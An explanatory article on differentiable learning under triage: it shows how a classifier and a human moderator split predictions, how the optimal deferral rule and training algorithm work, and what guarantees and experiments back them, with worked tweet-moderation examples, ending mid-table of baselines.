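# Differentiable learning to defer: training a classifier only on the cases it keeps from a human

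## Dividing predictions between a classifier and a human

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a model and a person share a prediction task. For each case, the model either predicts the answer or hands the case to the person, whose answer then stands. Researchers have tried this on content moderation, chest X-rays, skin lesions and galaxy classification. The motive, and the starting point of *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021), is that a model can match human experts on average and still do much worse than they do on some of the cases. If the model keeps the cases it handles well and people take the rest, the two together may be more accurate than either alone. The literature calls this complementarity.

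The terminology is inconsistent. "Algorithmic triage" and "learning to complement humans" refer to much the same problem as "learning to defer," a term some authors reserve for older methods with no human in the model.

### The system loss

Content moderation will serve as the running example. Okati and colleagues used 24,783 tweets containing words typical of hate speech. Three to five crowd workers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither.

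The input x is the text of a tweet, turned into numbers. The true label y is its correct category, and the human prediction h is the category a moderator picks, which may be wrong. The classifier f takes x, gives each category a probability, and predicts the most probable one. The rejector r also takes x and returns 0 if the classifier should predict, or 1 if the human should. The rejector can use only x because y is unknown when a new tweet comes in, and asking a moderator for h would use up the effort the system is meant to ration.

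The quantity to minimise is the system loss:

L(f, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · loss(f(x), y) + r(x) · loss(h, y) ], subject to E[r(x)] ≤ b

E is the average over tweets, labels and human predictions. If r(x) is 0, the second term vanishes and the classifier's loss counts. If r(x) is 1, only the human's loss counts, so even a terrible classifier prediction on a deferred tweet adds nothing to the loss.

The budget b limits the share of cases the system can defer to a human. If moderators can read 4,000 of every 10,000 tweets, then b is 0.4, and the classifier's coverage, the share of cases it keeps, must be at least 0.6. The system may well defer less than the budget allows.

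Moderators disagree with each other, so h is random even for a fixed tweet. Okati and colleagues proved that putting the average human answer into the formula biases the loss when the loss is squared error. Suppose the task is to score severity, the true score is 5, and moderators answer 3 or 7 equally often. Their average answer is 5, which gives a loss of zero, but whichever moderator gets the tweet will be off by 2, for a loss of 4. The difference between the two losses is the variance of the human answers.

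### Negative log-likelihood

The simplest loss is 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For training, most methods use a smoother loss, usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The NLL is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

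A moderator supplies a label without a probability, so computing the human's NLL requires an estimate of how likely a human is to label that tweet correctly. Okati and colleagues used the share of workers who chose the true label. If four out of five did, the estimate is 0.8 and the human loss is 0.223. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511 on the same tweet, which is 0.288 higher, so the human is the better choice.

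Five votes give a very coarse estimate, in steps of 0.2. The researchers also had no outside source for the true labels, so they used the workers' most common answer. The human loss on this dataset therefore measures disagreement among the workers, and a mistake shared by all five would count as a perfect score.

### Deferring is different from abstaining

Letting a classifier pass on hard cases is a much older idea than learning to defer. Chow analysed it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With this "reject option", the classifier may abstain for a fixed penalty c. Under 0-1 error, the best strategy is to predict when the chance of a mistake is below c and abstain when it is above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and c = 0.2, where the classifier predicts "positive"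 if the probability of the positive label is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

A cap on how often the classifier abstains can replace the cost of abstaining. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a cap when nobody can specify that cost and the bottleneck is how fast people can process abstentions, conditions that fit a moderation team fairly well. The choice matters less than one might expect, because Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a fixed cost and a required coverage lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the classifier abstains wherever its expected loss exceeds some threshold.

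Both versions leave out whoever deals with the case afterwards. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why a classifier's prediction may be uncertain: the labels may overlap for that kind of input, the model may be too simple, or the case may look unlike anything in the training data. None of these reasons guarantees that a human would do better.

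Deferral replaces the constant c with the human's own loss, so the loss from handing over a case depends on the human's skill on that case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the system loss in this general form and showed that it reduces to Chow's setting if the human's loss is the same constant on every case. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, illustrate the difference with a self-driving car on a winding road. A car with a reject option gives up control when it has low confidence in its own driving, whereas a car that can defer gives up control only if it predicts that the human will drive better.

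### The ideal rule

If the data's true probabilities were known, 0-1 error would have a simple solution, which Mozannar and Sontag proved:

- the classifier predicts the likeliest label given x;
- the rejector defers when P(h = y | x), the human's chance of being right, is at least as high as the probability of that likeliest label.

This is still the starting point for new work, for instance Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

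A limit on deferrals changes the rule only slightly. Okati and colleagues showed that, for any fixed classifier, the best policy is to defer the cases where the classifier's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The threshold is zero if the limit is generous and rises as the limit tightens. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) has a rule of the same form for a system with a penalty for each deferral instead of a limit.

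Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Say there are four equally common kinds of tweet, and the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Kind of tweet | Classifier right | Human right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abuse | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Community slang | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Sarcasm | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Fragments too short to judge | 35% | 40% | +5 points |

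The classifier alone would be right 57.5% of the time and the humans alone about 73.8%. The ideal rule keeps the plain abuse and defers everything else. It reaches 77.5%, which is better than either alone, so this system is complementary. If it can defer only half the tweets, it defers the slang and the sarcasm and gets about 76.3%. A reject option with the same limit would defer the sarcasm and the fragments, because the classifier is least confident on those. That system is right only about 68.8% of the time, which is worse than leaving everything to the humans, because half the tweets it defers are fragments that hardly anyone can judge.

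### How a human can beat the best possible classifier

The ideal rule compares the human with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier that uses only the input x. The human can still be more accurate because they may know things that x leaves out. For example, if 60% of tweets with a certain wording are offensive, a classifier that gets only the wording can be right about them at most 60% of the time. A moderator who can read the rest of the conversation could be right more often.

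Some evidence from emergency medicine suggests that doctors use information an algorithm lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,893 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score with nine inputs. The study sorted the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, so any algorithm using only those inputs must treat everyone in a group alike. Within the groups, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still tracked which patients went on to have a bad outcome. Most groups held only a handful of people, so the result holds on average and gives little idea of which patients most need a doctor's judgment. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors consider whether a patient takes anticoagulants,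 which the score omits. This probably explains part of the result.

A human can also outperform the available classifiers without any extra information, because those classifiers are flawed. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared radiologists with eight algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms were about equally good. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), every algorithm reported a collapse. Working only from the X-rays, three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in that group without a collapsed lung, though they also missed between 7% and 27% of those who had one. A better algorithm could remove this advantage, whereas the emergency doctors' advantage would survive any improvement that used the same nine inputs.

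Side information makes it harder to train the rejector, which doesn't have that information either and must learn to predict from x alone where the human tends to know more. Deferral also limits how much side information can help, because either the classifier or the human makes the whole decision. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four possible labels, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The classifier receives one fact and the human knows the other. Each is right half the time, and a rejector that has only the classifier's fact can't improve on that, although anyone with both facts would always be right.

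### Why the system loss is hard to minimise

The ideal rule suggests estimating the label probabilities and the human's chance of being right, then comparing them. This would work if the classifier could be any function, because the best prediction for each tweet would then be its most likely label, regardless of who handled the other tweets.

Real classifiers have a limited form and limited data, so fitting some cases better can mean fitting others worse. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example with two groups of cases. The human is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary between the labels. A classifier trained on all the cases is likely to separate neither group properly. If the human takes the larger group, a straight boundary does as well on the smaller one as any classifier could.

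So the best classifier depends on the allocation, the division of training cases between the classifier and the human, and the best allocation depends on where the classifier makes its errors, so neither can be chosen first. In the lecture *Learning under algorithmic triage*, Gomez Rodriguez illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a set of points. If a different group of points goes to the humans, the best line changes. Trying every allocation is infeasible because there are about 10^28 ways to defer 40 tweets out of 100, and each would need its own trained classifier. The problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently) even for ridge regression, one of the simplest models in statistics.

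A yes-or-no rejector is also hard to train with gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. Gradient descent calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well with NLL because a tiny change in the classifier's parameters slightly changes the probability it gives the true label. But a tiny change in the rejector's parameters gives gradient descent no useful direction, because it usually flips no decisions, leaving the gradient at zero, and when it does flip one, the loss jumps.

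Researchers have found three main ways around these obstacles. Hard allocation assigns each training case entirely to the classifier or the human. Differentiable triage, the method of Okati and colleagues, does this by comparing their losses on each case, updating the classifier on the cases it keeps, and repeating. Soft allocation uses a weight between 0 and 1 to divide the loss on every case between the two, as in a mixture loss that Pugnana and colleagues credit to 2018 work by Madras and colleagues. The third approach trains the classifier on every case, including those the human will end up handling. Some of these methods train the classifier and rejector jointly on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the system's error rate, while others train the classifier first and add the rejector afterwards. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls these single-stage and two-stage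 methods.

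## Training the classifier only on the cases it keeps

The argument for hard allocation is that the classifier should learn only from the tweets it will keep. Its loss on deferred tweets never counts, and training on them can make a simple classifier worse on the tweets it keeps.

Differentiable triage, the method of Okati and colleagues, is a simple way to train the classifier only on the cases it keeps. It works with any classifier that gradient descent can train, and it doesn't use the yes-or-no rejector until the classifier is trained.

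### Forerunners: ridge regression and support vector machines

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) asked how to train it when humans can take a certain number of the cases. Once the deferred cases are chosen, a formula gives the best weights, so the only hard part is choosing them. They proved that this choice is NP-hard using the special case where humans never err and large weights are not penalized. The task is then to choose which points to discard so that the regression fits the rest as well as possible, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard.

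They used a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with the machine handling every case, calculates how much deferring each one to a human would reduce the loss, defers the case with the largest reduction, and repeats until it reaches the limit. The algorithm has an approximation guarantee if the human errors are small relative to the numbers being predicted and the penalty is large enough. But it has to fit a separate regression for every candidate at every step, so deferring 40% of the 24,783 tweets would take nearly 200 million regressions.

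*Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) extended the approach to support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from both. Choosing the set is NP-hard there too. In a lecture on this line of work, Gomez Rodriguez says the key idea is to measure the human's errors with the same loss as the machine's. Otherwise, comparing the two case by case makes little sense. He also says that both solutions depend on the particular model and are hard to extend to deep learning, a gap that differentiable triage fills.

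### The best allocation for a fixed classifier

Take a classifier that won't change any more. For an input x, let ℓ_f(x) be the classifier's expected loss and ℓ_h(x) the human's. The difference between them is the gain from deferring:

g(x) = ℓ_f(x) − ℓ_h(x)

With this notation the system loss becomes

L(f, r) = E[ℓ_f(x)] − E[r(x) · g(x)]

The first term is the loss if the classifier handled everything, and the rejector can't change it. All the rejector can do is make the second term as large as possible. If there is no limit on deferrals, it should defer every case with a positive gain. If there is a limit, every deferral uses up the same amount of it, so the rejector should take the cases in descending order of gain and stop when the budget runs out or the gains reach zero. The gain at the stopping point is the threshold t, and the best policy is

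r*(x) = 1 if g(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.

This is Theorem 3 in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. Okati and colleagues also give a formula for the threshold: t is the value of τ, zero or higher, that minimises

τ · b + E[max(g(x) − τ, 0)]

τ can be thought of as a penalty on each deferral. The slope of this expression with respect to τ is b minus the share of cases whose gain exceeds τ, so the minimum is where exactly a share b of the cases is still worth deferring. If less than a share b of the cases has a positive gain, the slope is already positive at τ = 0, so t is zero and the budget has no effect.

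The four kinds of tweet from the earlier table had gains of −15, 35, 40 and 5 points. With b = 0.5, any threshold from 5 up to just under 35 points defers the slang and the sarcasm. With b = 0.75 or more, the threshold is zero and the fragments go to the moderators as well. With b = 0.6, the formula gives a threshold of 5 points, which the fragments equal but don't exceed, so the rule defers only half the tweets and leaves some of the moderators' time unused. To use that time, the rule would have to defer some of the fragments at random. When losses vary continuously, such ties are rare enough to ignore.

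Ties aside, the best policy for a fixed classifier never needs to split a case between the classifier and the human. This result is the best theoretical support for hard allocation. It also explains why deferral helps so often. If humans have a lower expected loss than the fully automated classifier on any group of cases, however small, deferring that group lowers the system loss (Proposition 2).

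### Making the objective differentiable

Theorem 3 makes it possible to remove the rejector from the problem altogether. Whatever the classifier, the best allocation follows from the two losses, so the system loss depends only on the classifier's parameters θ. When the budget isn't binding, each case simply goes to whoever has the lower expected loss:

L = E[min(ℓ_f(x), ℓ_h(x))]

The gradient of this expression is easy to work out. Where the classifier's loss is lower, the minimum equals ℓ_f(x), so the gradient is the classifier's own. Where the human's loss is lower, the minimum equals ℓ_h(x), which doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient is zero. Altogether,

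∇L = E[(1 − r*(x)) · ∇ℓ_f(x)]

This is ordinary training with the deferred cases left out. The objective has a kink where the two losses are equal, but standard neural networks have many such kinks and gradient descent still trains them.

When the budget binds, the threshold depends on the classifier and moves as the classifier learns, but the gradient formula is the same as without a binding budget. A tiny change in θ can only swap cases right at the threshold. Those cases all have the same gain, so swapping them leaves the system loss practically unchanged, a result economists know as the envelope theorem. The moving threshold is therefore less of an obstacle than Okati and colleagues suggest. They call it the main obstacle, and deal with it by holding the allocation fixed while the classifier trains and then recomputing it.

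Similar objectives appear elsewhere in statistics. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) describes training on partly corrupted data by repeatedly selecting a fixed fraction of the samples, those with the smallest current loss, and retraining on them. Differentiable triage with a binding budget would do the same if the human loss were equal on every case. *Agnostic Learning of Mixed Linear Regressions with EM and AM Algorithms* (2024) covers fitting several lines to a dataset when each point counts only towards the line that fits it best. The human in differentiable triage corresponds to one of those lines, but training doesn't change the human's predictions.

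These related methods minimize the smaller of two convex functions, which is generally not convex. Their objectives can therefore have several local minima, and gradient descent may converge to one that is not the global minimum.

### When a classifier trained on every case is suboptimal

Propositions 4 and 5 give conditions under which a classifier can be improved for use with a human. To illustrate, suppose three tweets have true severity scores of 1, 2 and 9, and the classifier is so simple that it must predict the same number for all of them. Under squared error, the best number is the average, 4, which gives losses of 9, 4 and 25. The human has a loss of 1 on each tweet and can take one of them. Deferring them would reduce the loss by 8, 3 and 24 respectively, so the tweet with a score of 9 goes to the human.

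At a prediction of 4, the gradients on the three tweets are 6, 4 and −10. They add up to zero because 4 is the best prediction when the classifier handles all three tweets. But the −10 comes from the deferred tweet. Without it, the gradients add up to 10, so lowering the prediction improves the fit on the two kept tweets. The best prediction for those two is 1.5, and retraining the classifier to predict it reduces the system loss from 4.67 to 0.5.

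Proposition 4 generalises this. For the best fully automated classifier, the average gradient over all cases is zero. If the average over the deferred cases isn't zero, the average over the kept cases can't be zero either, and a small step against that gradient lowers the system loss. Recomputing the allocation afterwards can only lower it further. By Proposition 5, any classifier, however it was trained, can be improved if the average gradient over its kept cases isn't zero. A zero average doesn't prove that the classifier is the best one, since the gradient is also zero at local minima with higher loss.

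Okati and colleagues slightly overstate Proposition 4 in their slides for the paper, where they say that training under triage helps as long as the fully automated classifier can't perfectly predict the deferred points. Suppose the three scores are 0, 4 and 8, and the human can take two tweets. The classifier again predicts 4, and the human takes the tweets with scores of 0 and 8. The classifier is badly wrong on both, but their gradients cancel out, and 4 is still the best prediction for the tweet it keeps.

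A more important exception is a classifier flexible enough to learn the true label probabilities. Some of its predictions will still be wrong, because the same text can have different labels. But under NLL its expected gradient is zero for every kind of input, so specialised training can't improve it. The propositions also don't give the size of any improvement.

### The algorithm

Okati and colleagues set out the training procedure as Algorithm 1. Training runs through the data in mini-batches, small groups of n cases:

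1. Compute the classifier's loss and the human's loss on each case in the batch.
2. Subtract the human loss from the classifier loss, and sort the cases from the lowest difference to the highest.
3. Count the cases with a negative difference, where the classifier already does better than the human. Call this number p.
4. Keep the first max((1 − b)n, p) cases and set the rest aside for the human.
5. Add up the classifier's gradients on the kept cases, divide by the size of the whole batch, and update the weights.
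6. Move on to the next mini-batch, and go through the data T times in all.

In step 4, the classifier must keep at least (1 − b)n cases because the human can take at most bn. If p is larger, it keeps p cases, because there is no point in deferring a case that the classifier handles better. The greedy algorithm for ridge regression always deferred as many cases as its limit allowed, although De and colleagues found that fewer deferrals could give better overall accuracy.

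Sorting also removes the need to compute the threshold. Because sorting a small batch is quick, training takes hardly any longer than it would without a human to defer to.

Here is one batch of five tweets with b = 0.4:

| Tweet | Classifier loss | Human loss | Difference | Who predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Classifier |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | Classifier |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | Human |
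| 4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | +1.1 | Human |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | Classifier |

The classifier does better on tweets 1 and 5, so p is 2, but it must keep three tweets because (1 − b)n is 3. Ranked by the difference in loss, those are tweets 1, 5 and 2. The human would do slightly better on tweet 2, but the budget covers only two tweets, and deferring 3 and 4 reduces the loss much more. The average loss with this allocation is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.34, compared with 0.68 if the classifier handled all five tweets and 0.42 if the human did.

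With b = 0.6, tweet 2 would go to the human as well and the average would fall to 0.32. Raising b further would change nothing, because p keeps tweets 1 and 5 with the classifier.

So far the classifier hasn't learned anything, so all the improvement comes from the allocation. Next it takes a gradient step on tweets 1, 2 and 5. Suppose that after some training the losses on these tweets are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4, while the losses on tweets 3 and 4 have risen to 1.1 and 1.9. The classifier's average loss over all five tweets is now 0.72, worse than before, but the system loss has fallen to 0.28. The classifier now also beats the human on tweet 2, so it no longer keeps any tweet only because of the budget.

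Applying the budget within each batch is an approximation, since Theorem 3 uses a single threshold for the whole population. If a batch consists mostly of community slang, the classifier still has to keep 60% of the batch. Larger batches reduce this problem.

### The rejector

The sorting rule can't run on new tweets, so Okati and colleagues train a rejector once the classifier is finished. They run the sorting rule on the training data one last time, mark each case as kept or deferred, and train a second neural network to predict the mark from x. In their experiments, this network had the same architecture as the classifier. The rejector can't reproduce the marks exactly because they depend on labels and human answers that it doesn't have.

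De and colleagues had done the same for ridge regression, with simpler ways to assign new cases. One was to give each new case to the human or the model, whichever had handled the most similar training case. They proved that this keeps the expected share of deferred cases the same as in training if the new inputs come from the training distribution.

No comparable result covers the accuracy of the rejector in differentiable triage. Okati and colleagues note that the task is to use noisy observations to find the region of inputs where the expected gain exceeds the threshold, which statisticians call level set estimation. They suggest that the theory of level set estimation might provide error bounds, but leave that to future work.

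### Where the pseudocode departs from the analysis

In the mathematical analysis, the first step trains the classifier on every case. Each later step uses the allocation that was best for the previous step's classifier and keeps it fixed throughout training. The pseudocode is in effect ordinary training with a filter on each batch. Both the pseudocode and the slides sort cases using the current weights, so the allocation can change with every mini-batch.

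This matters most at the start of training. An untrained classifier gives each of the three tweet labels a probability of about a third, so its loss is about 1.10 on every tweet. The human loss can't be higher than that, because the workers' most common answer counts as the true label and must have at least a third of the votes. So p starts close to zero. With b = 1, following the pseudocode exactly would leave the classifier with almost nothing to train on. With a smaller budget it does get some cases, but they are the ones with the highest human loss, the tweets the workers disagreed about most. It would be better to start with a round of training on all the cases, as the analysis does.

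### Estimating the human loss

When the human loss is computed from the workers' votes, the NLL is infinite if no worker chose the true label and exactly zero if all of them did. Okati and colleagues avoided both values by clipping such estimates, which moves them slightly away from 0 and 1.

The minimum probability used for clipping is arbitrary but can affect the allocation. If every human got a case wrong, its loss is 4.61 with a minimum of 0.01 and 6.91 with a minimum of 0.001. The humans can't all be wrong about a case in the hate speech data, because the workers' own votes define the truth, but they can be if the true labels come from another source, such as a biopsy.

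On some tweets, the workers all agree. With a maximum probability of 0.99, the human loss on such a tweet is 0.01, and the classifier can beat it only by giving the true label a probability above 0.99. A very good classifier that gives 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, which is 0.04 higher than the human's. This hardly matters when the budget is small, because other tweets offer larger gains, but with a large budget moderators read tweets that everyone finds easy and that the classifier would have got right.

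A handful of votes is also a noisy measurement. Suppose each worker has an 80% chance of labelling a certain kind of tweet correctly, independently of the others. All five will be right about a third of the time, which gives a loss of zero before clipping. Three or fewer will be right about a quarter of the time, which gives a loss of at least 0.51. Of two equally difficult tweets, one can therefore go to the classifier and the other to the workers by chance alone.

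Many datasets record only one human answer per case, which makes the share either 0 or 1. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, tested differentiable triage on such data and used 0-1 error for the comparison instead of NLL. The difference in losses can then only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the classifier and the human are both right or both wrong. This leaves the sorting with much less information for ranking cases.

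### NLL and accuracy can disagree

Even with perfect estimates, comparing NLLs can favour the less accurate party. A classifier that is right 70% of the time on a two-label task, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7, is perfectly calibrated. Its loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, when it is right, and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, when it is wrong, since it then gave the true label a probability of only 0.3. Its expected NLL is 0.61.

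If a human is also right 70% of the time on every case, the estimated probability that the human is right is 0.7, so the human loss is always −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The human and the classifier are equally accurate, but the human's average loss is far lower. A calibrated classifier would have to be right about 88.5% of the time to get its expected NLL down to 0.36.

This happens because the human estimate averages right and wrong answers before taking the logarithm, while each of the classifier's mistakes incurs the full penalty. If each human answer were scored as a forecast made with 70% confidence, the human's expected NLL would also be 0.61. Averaging human answers under squared error causes bias for a similar reason (Proposition 1).

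Individual cases can go wrong in either direction:

- The classifier gives the true label 0.45 and the other two labels 0.30 and 0.25. Its prediction is correct, with an NLL of 0.80. Three in five humans are right, for an NLL of 0.51. The comparison favours the human, who will be wrong 40% of the time.
- The classifier gives the true label 0.42 and another label 0.50. Its prediction is wrong, with an NLL of 0.87. Two in five humans are right, for an NLL of 0.92. The comparison favours the classifier, which is certain to be wrong.

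One remedy is to sort the cases by their expected 0-1 error and use NLL only for the gradient steps. The algorithm would still run, but the convergence proof would no longer apply, because it relies on the allocation and the gradient steps lowering the same loss. With different losses, a new allocation could raise the NLL and a gradient step could raise the error rate.

### How far the guarantees reach

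That proof is Proposition 6. With the allocation fixed, training lowers the loss on the kept cases if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the loss. With the classifier fixed, Theorem 3 gives the best allocation, so recomputing the allocation can't raise the loss. The system loss therefore falls at every step until neither training nor reallocation can lower it further. Okati and colleagues conclude that the method converges to a local minimum of the training loss.

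Proposition 6 doesn't quite cover the procedure in the pseudocode. Its proof assumes a gradient averaged over all the data and an allocation that stays fixed during each round. Mini-batches give noisy gradients that sometimes raise the loss, and the pseudocode keeps changing the allocation. The procedure is still a sensible way to reduce the average of the smaller losses.

The procedure can also stop at a bad local minimum. Suppose that 80% of tweets have a severity of 0 and 20% have a severity of 10, and the classifier must again predict a single number. The human loss is 1 on the mild tweets and 20 on the severe ones, and b is 0.8. Training on everything gives a prediction of 2, with losses of 4 on the mild tweets and 64 on the severe ones. The gains from deferring are 3 and 44, so all the severe tweets go to the human, along with as many mild ones as the budget allows. The classifier retrains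 on the remaining mild tweets and predicts 0. Its loss on mild tweets is now 0, so it keeps all of them, and the procedure stops with a system loss of 4. A classifier that predicted 10 could keep the severe tweets and leave the mild ones to the human, for a system loss of only 0.8. The procedure misses this solution because the initial classifier is even worse than the human on the severe tweets, so they are all deferred and the classifier is never retrained on them.

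For a stronger guarantee, Okati and colleagues add assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount Λmin, like a bowl without any flat parts. Its curvature can't exceed Λmax, its slope can't exceed H, and each round of training must reach the bottom of the bowl. Theorem 7 then puts the final system loss within

4H²Λmax / (Λmin²(1 − b)²)

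of the best possible value. This doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The method is also only sure to get into the neighbourhood of the optimum, and more training doesn't make that neighbourhood any smaller. It grows quickly with the budget, because the fewer cases the classifier keeps, the flatter its training loss can be. The factor 1/(1 − b)² is 2.8 at b = 0.4 and 25 at b = 0.8, and it goes to infinity as b approaches 1.

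The bound in Theorem 7 is too loose to be informative, even when all the assumptions hold. In the example with mild and severe tweets, the bound is 20,000, but the loss cannot exceed 100 for any prediction between 0 and 10. In general, any classifier of the chosen type satisfies the bound without training. Strong convexity makes the slope of the loss change by at least Λmin for every unit that the parameters move. Since the slope can never be steeper than H in either direction, no two settings of the parameters can be more than 2H/Λmin apart. Over that distance the loss can change by at most 2H²/Λmin, and the bound is always at least twice that, 4H²/Λmin.

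More recent theory on a related problem suggests what a useful guarantee would require. *Expectation Maximization (EM) Converges for General Agnostic Mixtures* (Ghosh, 2026) studies several models that divide a dataset between them and are trained on a smoothed version of the smallest loss. Training converges quickly to near the best solution, with some remaining error, if the loss is strongly convex, the starting point is already fairly close, and each case suits one model well and the others badly. The result doesn't apply directly to differentiable triage, because all of the models in Ghosh's setting learn, while the human in triage doesn't. But the need for a good starting point fits the example above, where the classifier began in the wrong valley.

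The algorithm lacks a global guarantee partly because the problem itself is hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and linear rejector that together do even slightly better than a coin flip on tasks where some such pair makes no mistakes. Practical methods can still succeed on particular datasets of this kind, but differentiable triage was among those that didn't get close to zero error on the synthetic data in their tests.

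## What specialised training does to the classifier

The guarantees for differentiable triage are weak, so the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments. Okati and colleagues ran one experiment on synthetic data, where the effect of specialised training is easy to follow, and two on real data.

### One curve for two patterns

The synthetic task is to predict a number y between 0 and 1 from a single input x. The true values lie on S-shaped curves of the form

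S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

where a larger θ makes the curve steeper. The researchers drew 72 values of x at random between −3 and 3. Depending on the stretch of x, the true value comes from a shallow curve (θ = 1) or a steep one (θ = 5). The classifier is a curve of the same form, and θ is its only parameter, so it can match either curve exactly but not both. The human predicts the true value plus random noise, and some stretches are noisier than others:

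| Stretch of x | True curve | Human's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | Shallow | 0.008 |
| −1.5 to 0 | Steep | 0.001 |
| 0 to 1.5 | Shallow | 0.004 |
| 1.5 to 3 | Steep | 0.002 |

A human who predicted everything would have an average loss of about 0.0038.

A classifier that has to fit all the points must trade accuracy at some for accuracy at others. For example, a curve with θ = 2 predicts 0.88 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.73, and 0.12 at x = −1, where the true value is 0.01. The human would do better at both points. If the classifier switches to the shallow curve, its loss drops from about 0.022 to zero at x = 1 but rises from 0.013 to 0.069 at x = −1. The increase doesn't matter if the human handles x = −1.

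Okati and colleagues compared four combinations of classifier and allocation, with no limit on deferrals except in the first, which has none:

| Classifier trained on | Allocation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All points | Classifier predicts everything | 0.0053 |
| All points | Best for this classifier | 0.0020 |
| Kept points only | Best for this classifier | 0.0009 |
| Kept points only | Best for the classifier trained on all points | 0.0031 |

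Okati and colleagues report in their slides that deferral alone cuts the loss by 62%, and that specialised training then cuts what is left by 55%. The second cut applies to only 38% of the original loss, so about three quarters of the total reduction comes from deferring to the human, which needs no change to the classifier.

The last row uses the specialised classifier with an allocation designed for the unspecialised one. Its loss is more than three times as high as with its own allocation, and higher than the unspecialised classifier's loss with the same deferrals. The specialised classifier has to predict some of the points that were left to the human during training. It therefore depends on its allocation, which could be a problem if the human or the budget changes later.

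The design favours specialising about as much as it could. The human is noisiest on the shallow stretches and most precise on the steep ones. A classifier that learned the shallow curve perfectly and left the rest to the human would have an average loss of 0.00075, close to the 0.0009 in the experiment. If it learned the steep curve and left the shallow stretches to the human, the loss would be 0.003. The true values also contain no noise, so a slightly more flexible classifier could learn the whole pattern and do without the human. The losses are for the training points, and the allocations were computed from the known answers, so no rejector had to allocate new cases. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real data look like this.

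### Tweets and galaxies

For the tests on real data, Okati and colleagues needed several human answers per case, which few public datasets have. They used Hatespeech, the tweet collection behind the running example, and data from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies online. More than 30 volunteers had labelled each galaxy as "early type", meaning smooth and elliptical, or "spiral". To limit computation, the researchers used a random 10,000 of the 61,577 Galaxy Zoo images, and they got similar results with other random subsets.

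The tweet classifier was a convolutional neural network, which detects short local patterns in its input. It received each tweet as a list of 100 numbers. The galaxy classifier was a 50-layer residual network, a standard design for image recognition. Both experiments used 60% of the cases for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

The researchers plotted the classifier's loss against the human's for 500 training cases at each of three successive training steps, with a budget of 0.4 for the tweets and 1 for the galaxies. At first the classifier's loss was similar across the cases. Later it was much lower on the kept cases and high on the deferred ones. Gomez Rodriguez says in his lecture that the model learns to specialise in one region and "gives up on the rest".

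The average training loss was also considerably lower at budgets of 0.4 and above than at small budgets. Some of that drop comes from selection, because deferring the cases where deferral helps most tends to remove the classifier's worst cases, which lowers the average even if the classifier learns nothing new. The high losses on deferred cases do not prove that specialising helps either, since a network usually gets worse at cases it stops training on. Testing whether it helps requires a direct comparison with a network trained on everything, using only the cases the classifier keeps.

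### The comparison with other methods

Okati and colleagues compared differentiable triage with four baselines, using the same type of network for all of them:

| Method | What the classifier trains on | Which cases go to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable triage | Kept cases | Those chosen by a learned rejector |
| Full automation triage | All cases | Those chosen by a learned rejector |
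| Score-based triage | All cases | Those where the classifier is least confident |
| Confidence-based triage | Kept cases | Those where the classifier's confidence is lowest, if it is below the human's average accuracy |
| Surrogate-based triage | All cases, with "defer" as an extra label | Those where "defer" scores highest relative to the likeliest label |

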